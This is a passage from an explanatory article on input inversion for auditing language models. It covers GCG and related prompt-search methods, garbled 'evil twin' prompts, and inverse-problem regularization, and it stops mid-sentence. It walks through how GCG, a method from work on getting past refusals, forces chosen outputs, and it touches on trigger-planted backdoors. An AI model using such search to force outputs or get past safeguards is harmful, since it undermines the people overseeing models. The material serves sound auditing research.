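# Searching for inputs that force a chosen output: when the result tells an auditor something about the model

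## What is the auditor searching for, and why?

Input inversion is the search for an input that makes a language model produce a given output. Auditors, who examine models for unwanted behaviour, choose an output that would worry them, called the target output, and run a program that searches for a prompt that produces it. The target output can be one exact string or a set of outputs with something in common, such as every reply that gives a wrong opening time.

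The search often succeeds, but it is harder to know what an auditor may infer from the success. The formula that the search maximises already shows this difficulty.

### The basic objective

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ after an input $x$:

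$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

So a language model is a conditional distribution: for any $x$, it fixes a probability for every possible $y$. Long products of small numbers are awkward, and researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This is the log-likelihood of the output. It is zero for an output with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the output becomes less probable. Suppose the target output is "over the lazy dog", and after some prompt its four words have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The product is about 0.32 and the log-likelihood is about −1.13, most of which comes from "lazy", the least probable word.

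In ordinary use somebody supplies $x$ and the model generates $y$. The auditor holds $y$ fixed, leaves the model's weights alone, and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \log P(y \mid x)$$

that is, the input after which the target output is most probable.

The phrase about the dog comes from *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* by Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), who point out that very different prompts do well on this objective. "The quick brown fox jumps" works because the target continues a familiar sentence. An instruction to repeat the phrase also works, but it only shows an auditor that the model can copy. Nothing in the formula favours one prompt over the other.

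### Why start from the output?

The usual way to test a model is to collect prompts, run them and read the replies. This can miss rare bad outputs, because test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, a service with a million queries a day will produce about one a day. A test of a thousand such queries has roughly a 0.1% chance of catching one.

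A behaviour can be rare because few inputs bring it out, or because it is an improbable reply to common inputs. Testers who draw a single reply per prompt are likely to miss improbable replies. Angell and colleagues put the same requests to five models ten thousand times each, and found that between six and sixty times as many requests drew at least one unwanted reply as when they took only the model's most probable reply.

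Starting from the output helps because the auditor can compute the log-likelihood of a target string in one pass through the model, however unlikely the string is, without waiting for the model to produce it. If a change to the prompt raises the string's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, no feasible amount of sampling would reveal the difference, but the search can detect it and keep the change. The auditor also no longer has to guess which question might bring the behaviour out. However, the auditor has to specify the output in advance, so the search never targets an output that nobody thought of.

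A rival approach is to estimate how often the behaviour will happen instead of searching for an input that triggers it. Jones and colleagues do this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, argue that such estimates are less useful to a developer than specific examples, which engineers can inspect for a cause and reuse as training data. That seems right if, as they require, the example could plausibly come up. They observe that searches without extra constraints often return inputs that no user would type.

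### Auditing as optimisation

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, gave auditing its first general statement as an optimisation problem. Their formulation is broader than the one above, because it lets the output vary as well as the input. The auditor writes a score $\varphi(x, y)$ that is high when a prompt and an output together show the behaviour of interest, and the search solves

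$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \varphi(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = y$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's greedy completion, the text that results from taking the most probable token at every step. The constraint makes sure that the model really does give this output to this prompt.

As it stands the constraint is hard to search with, because it either holds or fails and offers no sense of getting closer. Jones and colleagues therefore replace it with log-likelihood and maximise

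$$\varphi(x, y) + \lambda \log P(y \mid x)$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The replacement is safe in one direction. If $P(y \mid x)$ is above one half, then every token of $y$ has a probability above one half at its step, no other token can beat it, and $y$ must be the greedy completion. The converse fails. Ten tokens that each lead the field with probability 0.4 form the greedy completion and still have a joint probability of about one in ten thousand. An output can be what a model produces by default under greedy decoding and almost never appear, word for word, when a service samples its replies.

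One of their harmless examples is a prompt in French that the model completes in English. Here $\varphi$ adds up how French the prompt's tokens are and how English the output's tokens are, using scores from an existing language-identification model. On the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the search returned the prompt "estchef tenant", which the model completed with "in the city". This meets the objective even though the prompt is hardly a French phrase, because the scorer rates each token separately and ignores grammar and word order. They kept the scorer this crude because they had found in a related task that the search could fool a neural classifier, returning text that scored well without having the property they wanted.

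They also tried the simpler problem, in which the output is fixed in advance. The targets included the names of the hundred US senators then in office, and for GPT-2 the search found a working prompt in 72% of attempts. The successes included "Florida governor", which led to "Rick Scott", who had once held that office, and "Russia USPS chairman", which led to the name of a senator from Massachusetts. Only the Florida prompt resembles something a person might type, and it suggests that the model's facts may be out of date, which an auditor could check.

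To get more hits like the Florida one, Jones and colleagues added constraints. They banned the prompt from sharing any tokens with a fixed target, so that the model couldn't produce the target by repeating the prompt. They made some prompts begin with a set phrase such as "She said". They also added a term for fluency, which measures how probable the prompt is under a language model. Each of these is a regularizer, meaning an added constraint, penalty or procedure that selects among the many inputs that fit the target. A regularizer reflects what the auditor wants from an answer and doesn't depend on how the model responds to the prompt.

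The claim to be first needs some qualification. Five years earlier, He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, had listed rude and hostile sentences that a dialogue model should never produce and searched by log-likelihood for inputs that would produce them. They added a language model's score of the input so that the results would resemble what real users write. They also included targets with known answers, which later work could have done more often. One list held replies that the model had already given on test data, so a working input existed for each. On models trained on technical-support chats, the search found an input for 65% of these targets with one architecture and 83% with another. Another list held random strings of common words, and the search found no inputs for them.

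A search that misses between a sixth and a third of the inputs known to exist cannot show that a behaviour is absent. Jones and colleagues list certifying that a model lacks a failure as an open problem.

The experiments in the 2023 paper covered GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and the paper's algorithm now has many successors. Some are still token-level searches, the best known being GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). Others use a second language model to rewrite whole prompts based on earlier replies. In *CALM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an auditor model using reinforcement learning that requires only the target model's replies, not access to its weights. Li and colleagues trained "investigator" models to write a prompt for any given target. Other methods steer how the model's reply is sampled and leave the prompt mostly unchanged.

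Skapars and Manino compared several of these with equal compute, on one unwanted behaviour in a four-billion-parameter model. A judge model rated how strongly the behaviour appeared. Two token-level searches scored 32% and 34%, less than the 51% from drawing eight conversations per scenario and keeping the worst. Prompt rewriting reached 66%, and output steering 99.5%. The comparison covers a single setting, and both token-level searches ran without gradients, so we can infer little about GCG from it. Output steering also has a somewhat different aim, since it looks for a bad reply that the model could have given, whereas an input search looks for a prompt that makes the bad reply likely.

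### Three aims that look alike

People use this kind of search for at least three purposes, and a result that is useful for one can be worthless for the others.

Exact inversion is the attempt to recover the input that somebody actually used. It is a forensic task, in which an investigator has an output and wants to know what led to it. Elicitation search is the attempt to find any input that produces the target output, whether or not anyone ever used it. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, show the difference with a deliberately tiny language model. The question "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?" produced the reply "You should be ashamed of yourself", and so did a string of nonsense ending in "grossziewic". An investigator who has only the output text can't tell which of the two inputs was used.

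The remaining aim is to learn the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do over the inputs it is likely to receive, rather than what some input can make it do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such systematic tendencies "propensities" and distinguish them from capabilities. Philosophers have worried about the distinction for much longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest analysis is that a thing is disposed to break when struck if striking it would make it break. David Lewis's counterexample is a styrofoam dish within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears it apart whenever he hears the sound it makes. The dish would break if struck, but nobody would call it fragile for that reason. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that a thing has a disposition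 if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. On their account, a steel bar is not fragile even though some contrived arrangement would snap it.

The proposal carries over to language models quite well. Let $Y$ be the set of target outputs and $D$ a distribution over the inputs that the model is likely to receive. An elicitation search and a measurement of disposition then aim at different quantities:

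$$\max_x P(Y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[P(Y \mid x)\big]$$

The maximum can be close to one while the average is close to zero. Critics of Manley and Wasserman object that nobody knows how to weigh the cases against each other. An auditor can at least specify a $D$, such as last month's queries, although next year's users may ask different things. A plain average can also hide a strong disposition. If somebody has trained a model to misbehave whenever a particular pattern, a trigger, appears in the input, its average over ordinary traffic would be almost zero, but it would still be strongly disposed to misbehave in response to the trigger. A claim about disposition should therefore name the condition as well as the behaviour. Elicitation search is attractive because it might reveal a condition nobody had thought to test.

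The aims can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A museum that opens every Sunday runs a chat assistant, and a visitor complains that it told her "The museum is closed on Sundays." The auditor takes that sentence as the target output. The search returns the input "notice}} Sundays shut =museum ofthe", which gives the target a probability of 0.82 (a log-likelihood of about −0.2), so the search succeeds if the aim is elicitation.

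The visitor had typed "Can I bring my kids this weekend?", after which the false sentence has a probability of 0.03 and a log-likelihood of about −3.5. Exact inversion has failed, and more computing time would not help, because her question scores lower on the objective than the nonsense string. The auditor has not learned the assistant's disposition either. The search could return the same string with the same score whether 3% of all weekend questions get the false reply or her wording was a fluke and hardly any other question produces it. In the first case, the museum would want to fix the problem today.

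The auditor can then repeat the search on a reference model, a comparable model without the suspected behaviour. For the museum, this might be the same assistant after engineers have corrected its opening hours and confirmed the correction on ordinary questions. If the search finds an equally strong string for the reference model, the original string is not evidence of a fault in the assistant. Controls of this kind are not yet routine. *Propensity Inference* (2026) cites criticism that research on model propensities has relied on anecdotes and lacked proper control conditions. Measurements of a model's internals need controls too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that these measurements shift after fine-tuning of any kind, so an evaluator has to compare them with those from a matched model fine-tuned on benign data.

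## How does the search work, and why does it return unreadable strings?

Real searches return strings much like the invented one in the museum example. Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would make chat models produce harmless text, such as Wikipedia sentences, news headlines and lines from office emails (*Talking Nonsense*, 2024). One target was "Pet of the Day: September 27, 2017". The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model produced it after a prompt that starts "Nabsolwiki od Pet of" and continues with similar nonsense, including "DAY2" and "Septurus".

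Researchers disagree about how much of the strings' unreadability comes from the search method and how much from the way models process text. Judging this requires knowing how the search picks its tokens.

### Text has no small steps

Gradient descent is the standard way to optimise anything in a neural network. A program calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect a loss, shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Input inversion adjusts the prompt $x$, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the target output $y$: $L(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$.

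Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "Sunday" to "Monday". But the model's first layer uses a table to convert each token to an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, which can be changed by tiny amounts. The rest of the model computes a smooth function of the embeddings, so gradient descent works well on them. However, its first step already produces vectors that match no token and so can't be entered as text. Checking every prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ prompts of twenty tokens.

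### One step of GCG

Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023, in work on getting past models' refusals. It uses the gradient only to decide which changes are worth trying. Suppose the target output is again "The museum is closed on Sundays." and the prompt currently consists of four exclamation marks, a common starting point. (The numbers in this example are made up.)

The program first writes each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the loss is a smooth function of the vector's entries.

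One backward pass through the model then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. For each position $i$ in the prompt, the gradient has an entry $g_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, including all the tokens that the prompt doesn't contain. Swapping the current token $a$ for $v$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the gradient predicts that the loss will change by

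$$L(x_{i:\,a \to v}) - L(x) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,a}$$

If the entries at the third position are 0.4 for "!", −2.1 for "Sunday" and −1.6 for "shut", the predicted change from replacing "!" with "Sunday" is −2.1 − 0.4 = −2.5, and with "shut" it is −2.0. A single backward pass gives these predictions for all 640,000 possible swaps in a twenty-token prompt.

The program next shortlists tokens for each position, usually the 256 with the most negative entries. It picks perhaps 512 swaps at random from these lists and runs the model on each altered prompt to get the true loss. If the loss was 19.0 at the start, "Sunday" might lower it to 18.2 and "shut" to 16.9, even though the gradient favoured "Sunday". If no other swap lowers it further, the program keeps "! ! shut !" and begins again from there. A typical run repeats this 500 times.

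The predictions are noisy because a gradient only describes the area close to a point, and swapping a token moves far from that point. GCG therefore tests its candidates before keeping one.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the tokens make sense together. Most single swaps spoil the grammar of a readable sentence, so even a search that starts from good English soon turns it into gibberish. Unreadable strings can also score very well. Cherepanova and Zou compared theirs with a plain instruction to repeat the target sentence. With Wikipedia sentences as targets, LLaMA-2 gave each target token a typical probability of about 0.55 after the gibberish and only 0.15 after the instruction. In Vicuna, another chat model of the same size, the probability was 0.77 after the gibberish and 0.91 after the instruction, so the search had failed to find a better prompt that was also readable.

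GCG also cannot force every output. With twenty-token prompts and 1,000 steps, Cherepanova and Zou got LLaMA-2 to produce the exact target sentence from Wikipedia in 40% of attempts, and Vicuna in 66%. For targets of up to ten tokens, the rates rose to 71% and 91%. Lengthening the prompt to thirty tokens raised LLaMA-2's rate on Wikipedia sentences to 67%. When the targets were random strings of tokens, the success rate fell below 3%.

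### Relaxing the tokens, or doing without gradients

Another family of methods lets the prompt leave the set of real tokens for a while and brings it back later. PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps a set of continuous vectors $\xi$ alongside the text. At each step it rounds every vector to the nearest token embedding, computes the gradient at the rounded prompt, and applies that gradient to the unrounded vectors. In the notation of *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), with a step size $\eta$, this is

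$$\xi_{t+1} = \xi_t - \eta \, \nabla L\big(\mathrm{Proj}_E(\xi_t)\big)$$

The vectors can therefore accumulate many small updates before one of them ends up nearest to a different token and the text changes. PEZ is still used for prompts to image models, for instance as a baseline in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Two other methods put a mixture of tokens at each position, so the model receives a weighted average of embeddings, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes a gradient step on the weights, moves them back to the closest valid mixture, and ends by choosing the token with the largest weight at each position. GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack) treats the weights as probabilities, draws approximate samples that gradients can pass through, and adjusts the probabilities until the samples score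 well. The weak point is rounding each mixture to a single token, because a blend of three tokens may fit the target well when none of the three does alone. An auditor can also skip the rounding and keep the vectors as a soft prompt, but then has to find another way to put them into words.

Beam search needs no gradients and builds the prompt from left to right. It keeps a small number of partial prompts, extends each with several likely next tokens from a language model, scores every extension by how probable it makes the target output, and keeps the best few. Because the candidates come from a language model's predictions, the results tend to read better than GCG's. However, the search cannot revise early tokens.

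Some searches need only the model's outputs. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes one that picks points in a space of embeddings, rounds them to tokens, generates images, and uses the images' scores to choose the next points. The researchers searched for prompts that produced pictures of dogs, and banned obvious words such as "puppy" and "labrador". One prefix they found, beginning "turbo lhaff", made an image generator draw dogs when the rest of the prompt asked for a picture of a mountain.

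For years, each of these methods had its own codebase, and its developers tested it under their own conditions. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) combines them in a common toolbox that splits every search into four parts: the model, the loss, the optimiser, and the text around the prompt together with its target. A user can replace one part without changing the others. The toolbox includes 17 optimisers and 16 losses. An auditor can easily use it to run the same search on a suspect model and a reference model.

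Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran 14 optimisers on four open models, giving each the same compute budget to force a chosen opening to a reply, and ranked them by the loss they reached. HotFlip, an ancestor of GCG that relies much more on the gradient, came last. PEZ, GBDA and the beam searches also did poorly, although some of the beam searches stopped after using less than a tenth of the budget. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. A variant called PAL did best, at about 3. When random numbers replaced PAL's gradient, its rank slipped to about 5, which is not statistically distinguishable from GCG's. So the gradient helps, but a search that makes random swaps and keeps those that lower the loss can still do fairly well. The ranking measures only loss, so it doesn't show which optimiser returns the most informative prompts.

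### Evil twins

A search for a single sentence leaves open whether an unreadable string can stand in for a natural prompt more generally. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested this by trying to match everything a model might say in response to a prompt. They took a natural prompt $p^*$, sampled 100 replies to it from Vicuna-7B, and used GCG to find a prompt $p$ that made all 100 replies as probable as possible. They measured success with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of replies:

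$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

The divergence is zero only if both prompts lead to the same distribution. Its first term doesn't depend on $p$, so making the sampled replies more probable is the same as lowering the estimated divergence. The search therefore uses the earlier objective, summed over many outputs.

For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same 100 replies and asked what the prompt might have been. For "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. The search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which has a divergence of 4.4. A typical reply is therefore about 80 times more probable after the original prompt than after the garbled one, and about twelve million times more probable than after GPT-4's question.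 These factors build up over a whole reply, and some of the difference is probably superficial, because a question and an instruction may draw replies with the same content but different opening words, which increases the divergence a lot.

The result also depends on where the search starts. Over 100 prompts, GCG won only 54% of comparisons with GPT-4 when it started from arbitrary tokens, but 92% when it started from GPT-4's guess.

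The garbled prompts often work on other models, including closed ones whose gradients outsiders can't compute. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to a range of models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original prompt. On Vicuna, the model they had optimised the strings for, 71 replies got the top mark. The count was 75 for Gemini Pro, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. This is a looser test than the divergence, because a model could pass it by picking out "stars" and guessing the rest. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the strings exploit a quirk of one network.

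### Do the strings mean anything to the model?

In the same paper's soil example, the original prompt is "Name two ways to aerate soil." and the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". The search started from GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", so "aerate soil" could be left over from that. But the string also contains "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two", and neither is in the guess. It seems the search recovered "two ways" from the replies.

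Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such strings token by token. They used GCG to find ten-token prompts for sentences that the model Pythia-6.9B had written, kept the 208 that reproduced the sentence exactly, then deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens. In 73% of the strings, they could delete at least one token without changing the output. These removable tokens were disproportionately digits, punctuation and bits of code. They most likely appear because GCG fixes the prompt's length in advance and has to fill every position.

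Unlike the earlier tokens, the final token could rarely be removed or replaced. It usually leads naturally into the target output. For example, one nonsensical string containing "autoimmune" and "antibodies" ends in "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues." Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair that joins the prompt to the output is about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

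The tokens in between are either fillers or keywords. A filler has to be there, but hundreds of unrelated tokens would work equally well in its place. Only a few tokens work in place of a keyword, and they are often related to it, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing a keyword can change the output in a sensible way. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Such cases are rare. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output, and in 59% of those, the new word was closer in meaning to the new token than the old word was, compared with the 50% expected if there were no connection.

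They then made the same changes to natural prompts, with similar effects. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens in a natural prompt without changing the model's continuation, and the last token again mattered most. This suggests that unreadable strings work for much the same reasons as ordinary sentences, and that people overestimate how much of an ordinary sentence the model uses.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Cherepanova and Zou found that deleting or replacing one token broke more than 70% of their strings, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing single tokens with a placeholder for unknown words disturbed the garbled prompts more than the natural ones. That conflicts somewhat with Rakotonirina and colleagues' results, but the tests differ. Their natural prompts were about four times as long as the optimised strings,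 so they had more tokens to spare, and a placeholder is itself unusual in a prompt.

Models also represent garbled and natural prompts differently. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) produced garbled twins of natural prompts for 17 open models of up to three billion parameters. The twins relied on tokens that are rare in the training data. The authors suspect that models have learned such tokens poorly, which may give the tokens too much influence on the search. A simple classifier could tell twins from natural prompts using a handful of the model's internal activations. In the instruction-tuned models, the representations of a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and became similar again only in the last few. This suggests that a model can produce the same output by a partly different route.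 But the routes can't be entirely separate, because switching off the most distinctive activations did about as much damage to natural prompts as to twins.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim that unreadable strings carry meaning, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of short texts that two models could translate back into the original, then asked other models questions about the content. The texts described things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Five models that had played no part in the search answered 80% of the questions correctly from the garbled text, compared with 98% from the original and 54% from a version with the words shuffled and some symbols added. On simple arithmetic problems the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%. So the search adds something that other models can use,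 beyond scattered keywords. But Duan and colleagues started from the shuffled words of the original, and their method worked much less well when they banned those words. They also selected strings that models could translate. An auditor who searches for a target output doesn't select for this, so has no reason to expect the result to translate into anything.

Both readings are partly right, in proportions that vary from string to string. The fillers and odd punctuation result largely from the fixed length and from changing one token at a time, while the keywords and the final token work much as they would in normal text. An auditor tends to learn little from the meaningful tokens, because most are related to the target output. "Sundays", "shut" and "museum" would make almost any language model more likely to write that a museum is closed on Sundays. Occasionally a string is more informative.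 Cherepanova and Zou's prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", although the sentences never did, which suggests that the models associate such sentences with their source.

An auditor may learn more from success rates over many targets than from the wording of any one string. Cherepanova and Zou collected 60 sentences stating facts from the Harry Potter books and ran GCG on LLaMA-2 and on a copy fine-tuned to forget the books. The search succeeded for 66% of the sentences on the original model and 36% on the copy. The fine-tuning had made the sentences harder to force, but a working string for any one sentence could have come from either model.

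## What does inverse-problem theory say about a search with many answers?

Engineers who build medical scanners dealt with searches that have many answers long before language models existed. A CT scanner sends X-rays through a patient from many directions and records how much of each beam comes out. Simple physics is enough to predict these readings if you know what is inside the body. The scanner's computer has to work out what is inside the body from the readings, which is an inverse problem. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, write the general case as $y = F(x)$, where $x$ is the unknown object, $y$ is the measurement, and $F$ is a known function called the forward mapping. In input inversion, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the target output and $F$ is the language model.

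Inverse-problem theory distinguishes what the measurements determine from what the solution method adds. An auditor who finds a string such as "notice}} Sundays shut =museum ofthe" needs to make the same distinction.

### Hadamard's three conditions

*Methods of Solving Ill-Posed Problems* (2012) credits the mathematician Jacques Hadamard with the standard definition of a well-posed problem, which he gave in 1902. A solution must exist for every possible $y$, be unique, and be stable, meaning that a small change in $y$ changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed, and prompt search can fail all three.

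Whether a solution exists depends on what counts as an input. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied networks whose inputs can be any continuous vectors, as in a soft prompt. They proved that, for all settings of the weights except a set of measure zero, transformers built like GPT-3 can produce any output. This is because each layer rescales its input before processing it, which keeps the result within a fixed range, and then adds that result to the original input. To find an input that produces a given vector, one can start from that vector and correct for the added result. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some correction works.

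Text prompts are isolated points among these vectors, so the proof doesn't cover them. Under greedy decoding, ten-token prompts cannot reach most twenty-token outputs, because there are far more such outputs than prompts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions another obstacle, the softmax bottleneck, which may leave a model unable to predict some tokens at all. But if a service samples its replies, every output has some probability above zero after every prompt, and the auditor has to decide how high a probability is enough. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that their result doesn't make the input feasible to find.

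Uniqueness fails on a much larger scale, as a count shows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, there are $50{,}000^{10}$ or about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and $50{,}000^{5}$ or about $3 \times 10^{23}$ outputs of five tokens. Under deterministic decoding each prompt leads to exactly one five-token output, so the average number of prompts per output is

$$\frac{50{,}000^{10}}{50{,}000^{5}} = 50{,}000^{5} \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

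This is only an average. Some outputs may have no ten-token prompt, and commonplace ones probably have far more than their share.

Requiring readable text shrinks the set of possible answers but doesn't reduce it to one. Suppose, as a rough guess, that a sensible writer has about 50 plausible choices for each token. Then there are about $10^{17}$ sensible ten-token prompts and $3 \times 10^{8}$ sensible five-token outputs. If sensible prompts lead to sensible outputs, each of these outputs has about 300 million sensible prompts on average.

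*PTP* (2026) describes a model trained to run backwards, predicting the tokens of a prompt from the response that followed. Sampling repeatedly for the same response produced several plausible prompts, sometimes including the original. The alternatives kept the original's general intent, and an auditor may not care which of several paraphrases the search returns. The choice matters when the candidates support different conclusions, for example when one is a visitor's innocent question and another is an instruction to repeat a sentence.

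Skapars and colleagues state that a search can identify the original prompt with certainty only if its loss is zero for that prompt and above zero for every other. A loss that compares only the text the model produces under greedy decoding meets the first requirement but not the second, because every prompt that produces the target text has a loss of zero.

Stability is harder to define for prompts, because text has no arbitrarily small changes, but near ties can produce a similar kind of instability. If the museum's nonsense string gives the target a log-likelihood of −0.20 and an unrelated string gives it −0.21, dropping the full stop from the target could shift both scores by a few hundredths and reverse their order. The search would then return an entirely different string, although the assistant and the target's meaning are unchanged. An auditor who reads significance into the winning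 string's particular words is therefore relying on a detail that a trivial edit to the target can change.

### Why small errors can ruin an answer

In physical measurement, instability usually shows up as sensitivity to noise. Suppose a device records a car's position every hundredth of a second, with errors of up to one centimetre, and the car's speed is estimated by dividing the difference between successive positions by the time between them. If two successive errors are each one centimetre in opposite directions, the estimate is wrong by two centimetres per hundredth of a second, or two metres per second. Recording the position every thousandth of a second raises the possible error to twenty metres per second.

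In *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, Bednarski and Roith (2025) use differentiation, the general form of this problem, as their main example of instability. They note that a linear problem of this kind with finitely many readings always passes Hadamard's stability test. The test requires only that the error in the answer shrink to zero as the error in the data does, and it doesn't limit the ratio of the answer's error to the data's error. A problem where this ratio can be very large is called ill-conditioned, and in practice this can be just as damaging as instability.

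For a linear forward mapping, which is a matrix $A$, the singular value decomposition shows exactly where the errors grow. It splits the object and the measurement into matching components so that $A$ acts on each one separately, multiplying component $i$ by a number $s_i$, its singular value. If the measurement of that component also contains noise $e_i$, then

$$y_i = s_i x_i + e_i \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{y_i}{s_i} = x_i + \frac{e_i}{s_i}$$

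Dividing by $s_i$ to recover $x_i$ also divides the noise by $s_i$. When the singular value $s_i$ is small, the component barely affects the measurement, so even slight noise can obscure it. In a blurred photograph, the fine details have small singular values, so naive sharpening fills the picture with speckle.

If an object has components $(1, 0.2)$ and the measurement operator has singular values $(1, 0.05)$, the measurements without noise are 1 and 0.01. Adding an error of 0.05 to each gives 1.05 and 0.06, and dividing by the singular values gives an estimate of $(1.05, 1.2)$. The first component is 5% too high, while the second is six times its true value, even though both measurements had the same error.

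Tikhonov regularization, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, gives up on fitting the measurements exactly. It chooses the $x$ that minimises

$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + a\|x\|^2$$

The first term measures how badly $x$ fits the data, the second grows with the size of $x$, and the number $a$ sets how much the second term counts. For a single component the expression is $(s x - y)^2 + a x^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

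$$x = \frac{s\,y}{s^2 + a} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + a} \cdot \frac{y}{s}$$

The method therefore multiplies the naive answer $y/s$ by $s^2/(s^2+a)$. This factor is close to one for components the data determine well and close to zero for those they hardly determine. With $a = 0.0125$, the factors in the example are about 0.99 and 0.17, and the estimate becomes about $(1.04, 0.2)$.

The second component comes out right only because $a$ happens to suit this object. The measurements 1.05 and 0.06 could just as well have come from the object $(1.05, 1.2)$ with no noise. Tikhonov regularization would still return $(1.04, 0.2)$, while the naive estimate would be exactly right. The two measurements can't determine which object produced them, so the choice of 0.2 over 1.2 comes from the penalty.

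Melnyk and Neumayer prove that if exact inversion is unstable, no regularization method has an error bound that holds for every possible object and also shrinks to zero as the noise does. Such bounds become possible with an assumption about the object, such as that it is smooth, but they are guaranteed only if the assumption is true.

A singular value of exactly zero is the case most like prompt search. The measurement then contains no information about the corresponding component, so any value fits equally well and the solution is not unique. Tikhonov regularization sets that component to zero, whatever its true value. Melnyk and Neumayer show that as the noise and the weight $a$ shrink to zero together, at suitable rates, the method converges to the smallest exact solution. So a regularizer can determine part of the answer even when there is no noise to suppress.

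### A penalty is an assumption about the answer

Adding $\|x\|^2$ amounts to assuming that the object is probably small. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If $p(x)$ is a prior, here a probability distribution over objects that somebody fixes before seeing the measurement, then the probability of an object given the measurement is

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}$$

To find the most probable object, take the logarithm and drop $p(y)$, which is the same for every $x$. What remains is to maximise

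$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term rewards fitting the data. The second acts as a penalty, since maximising $\log p(x)$ is the same as minimising $-\log p(x)$. Conversely, subtracting a penalty $R(x)$ with weight $\lambda$ has the same effect as using a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, as long as those values can be scaled to add up to one.

Bednarski and Roith work this out for Tikhonov's penalty. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior for each component is a bell curve around zero with variance $\tau^2$. The most probable object is then the one that minimises

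$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|Ax - y\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|x\|^2$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives Tikhonov's formula with $a = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. In the example, a noise level of 0.05 and a weight of 0.0125 give a $\tau$ of about 0.45, so choosing that weight meant assuming that components typically lie within about 0.45 of zero. Under this assumption, 0.2 is an ordinary value, while 1.2 is almost three standard deviations from zero.

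For a language model, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability $P(y \mid x)$ that the model already computes, so the regularized search maximises

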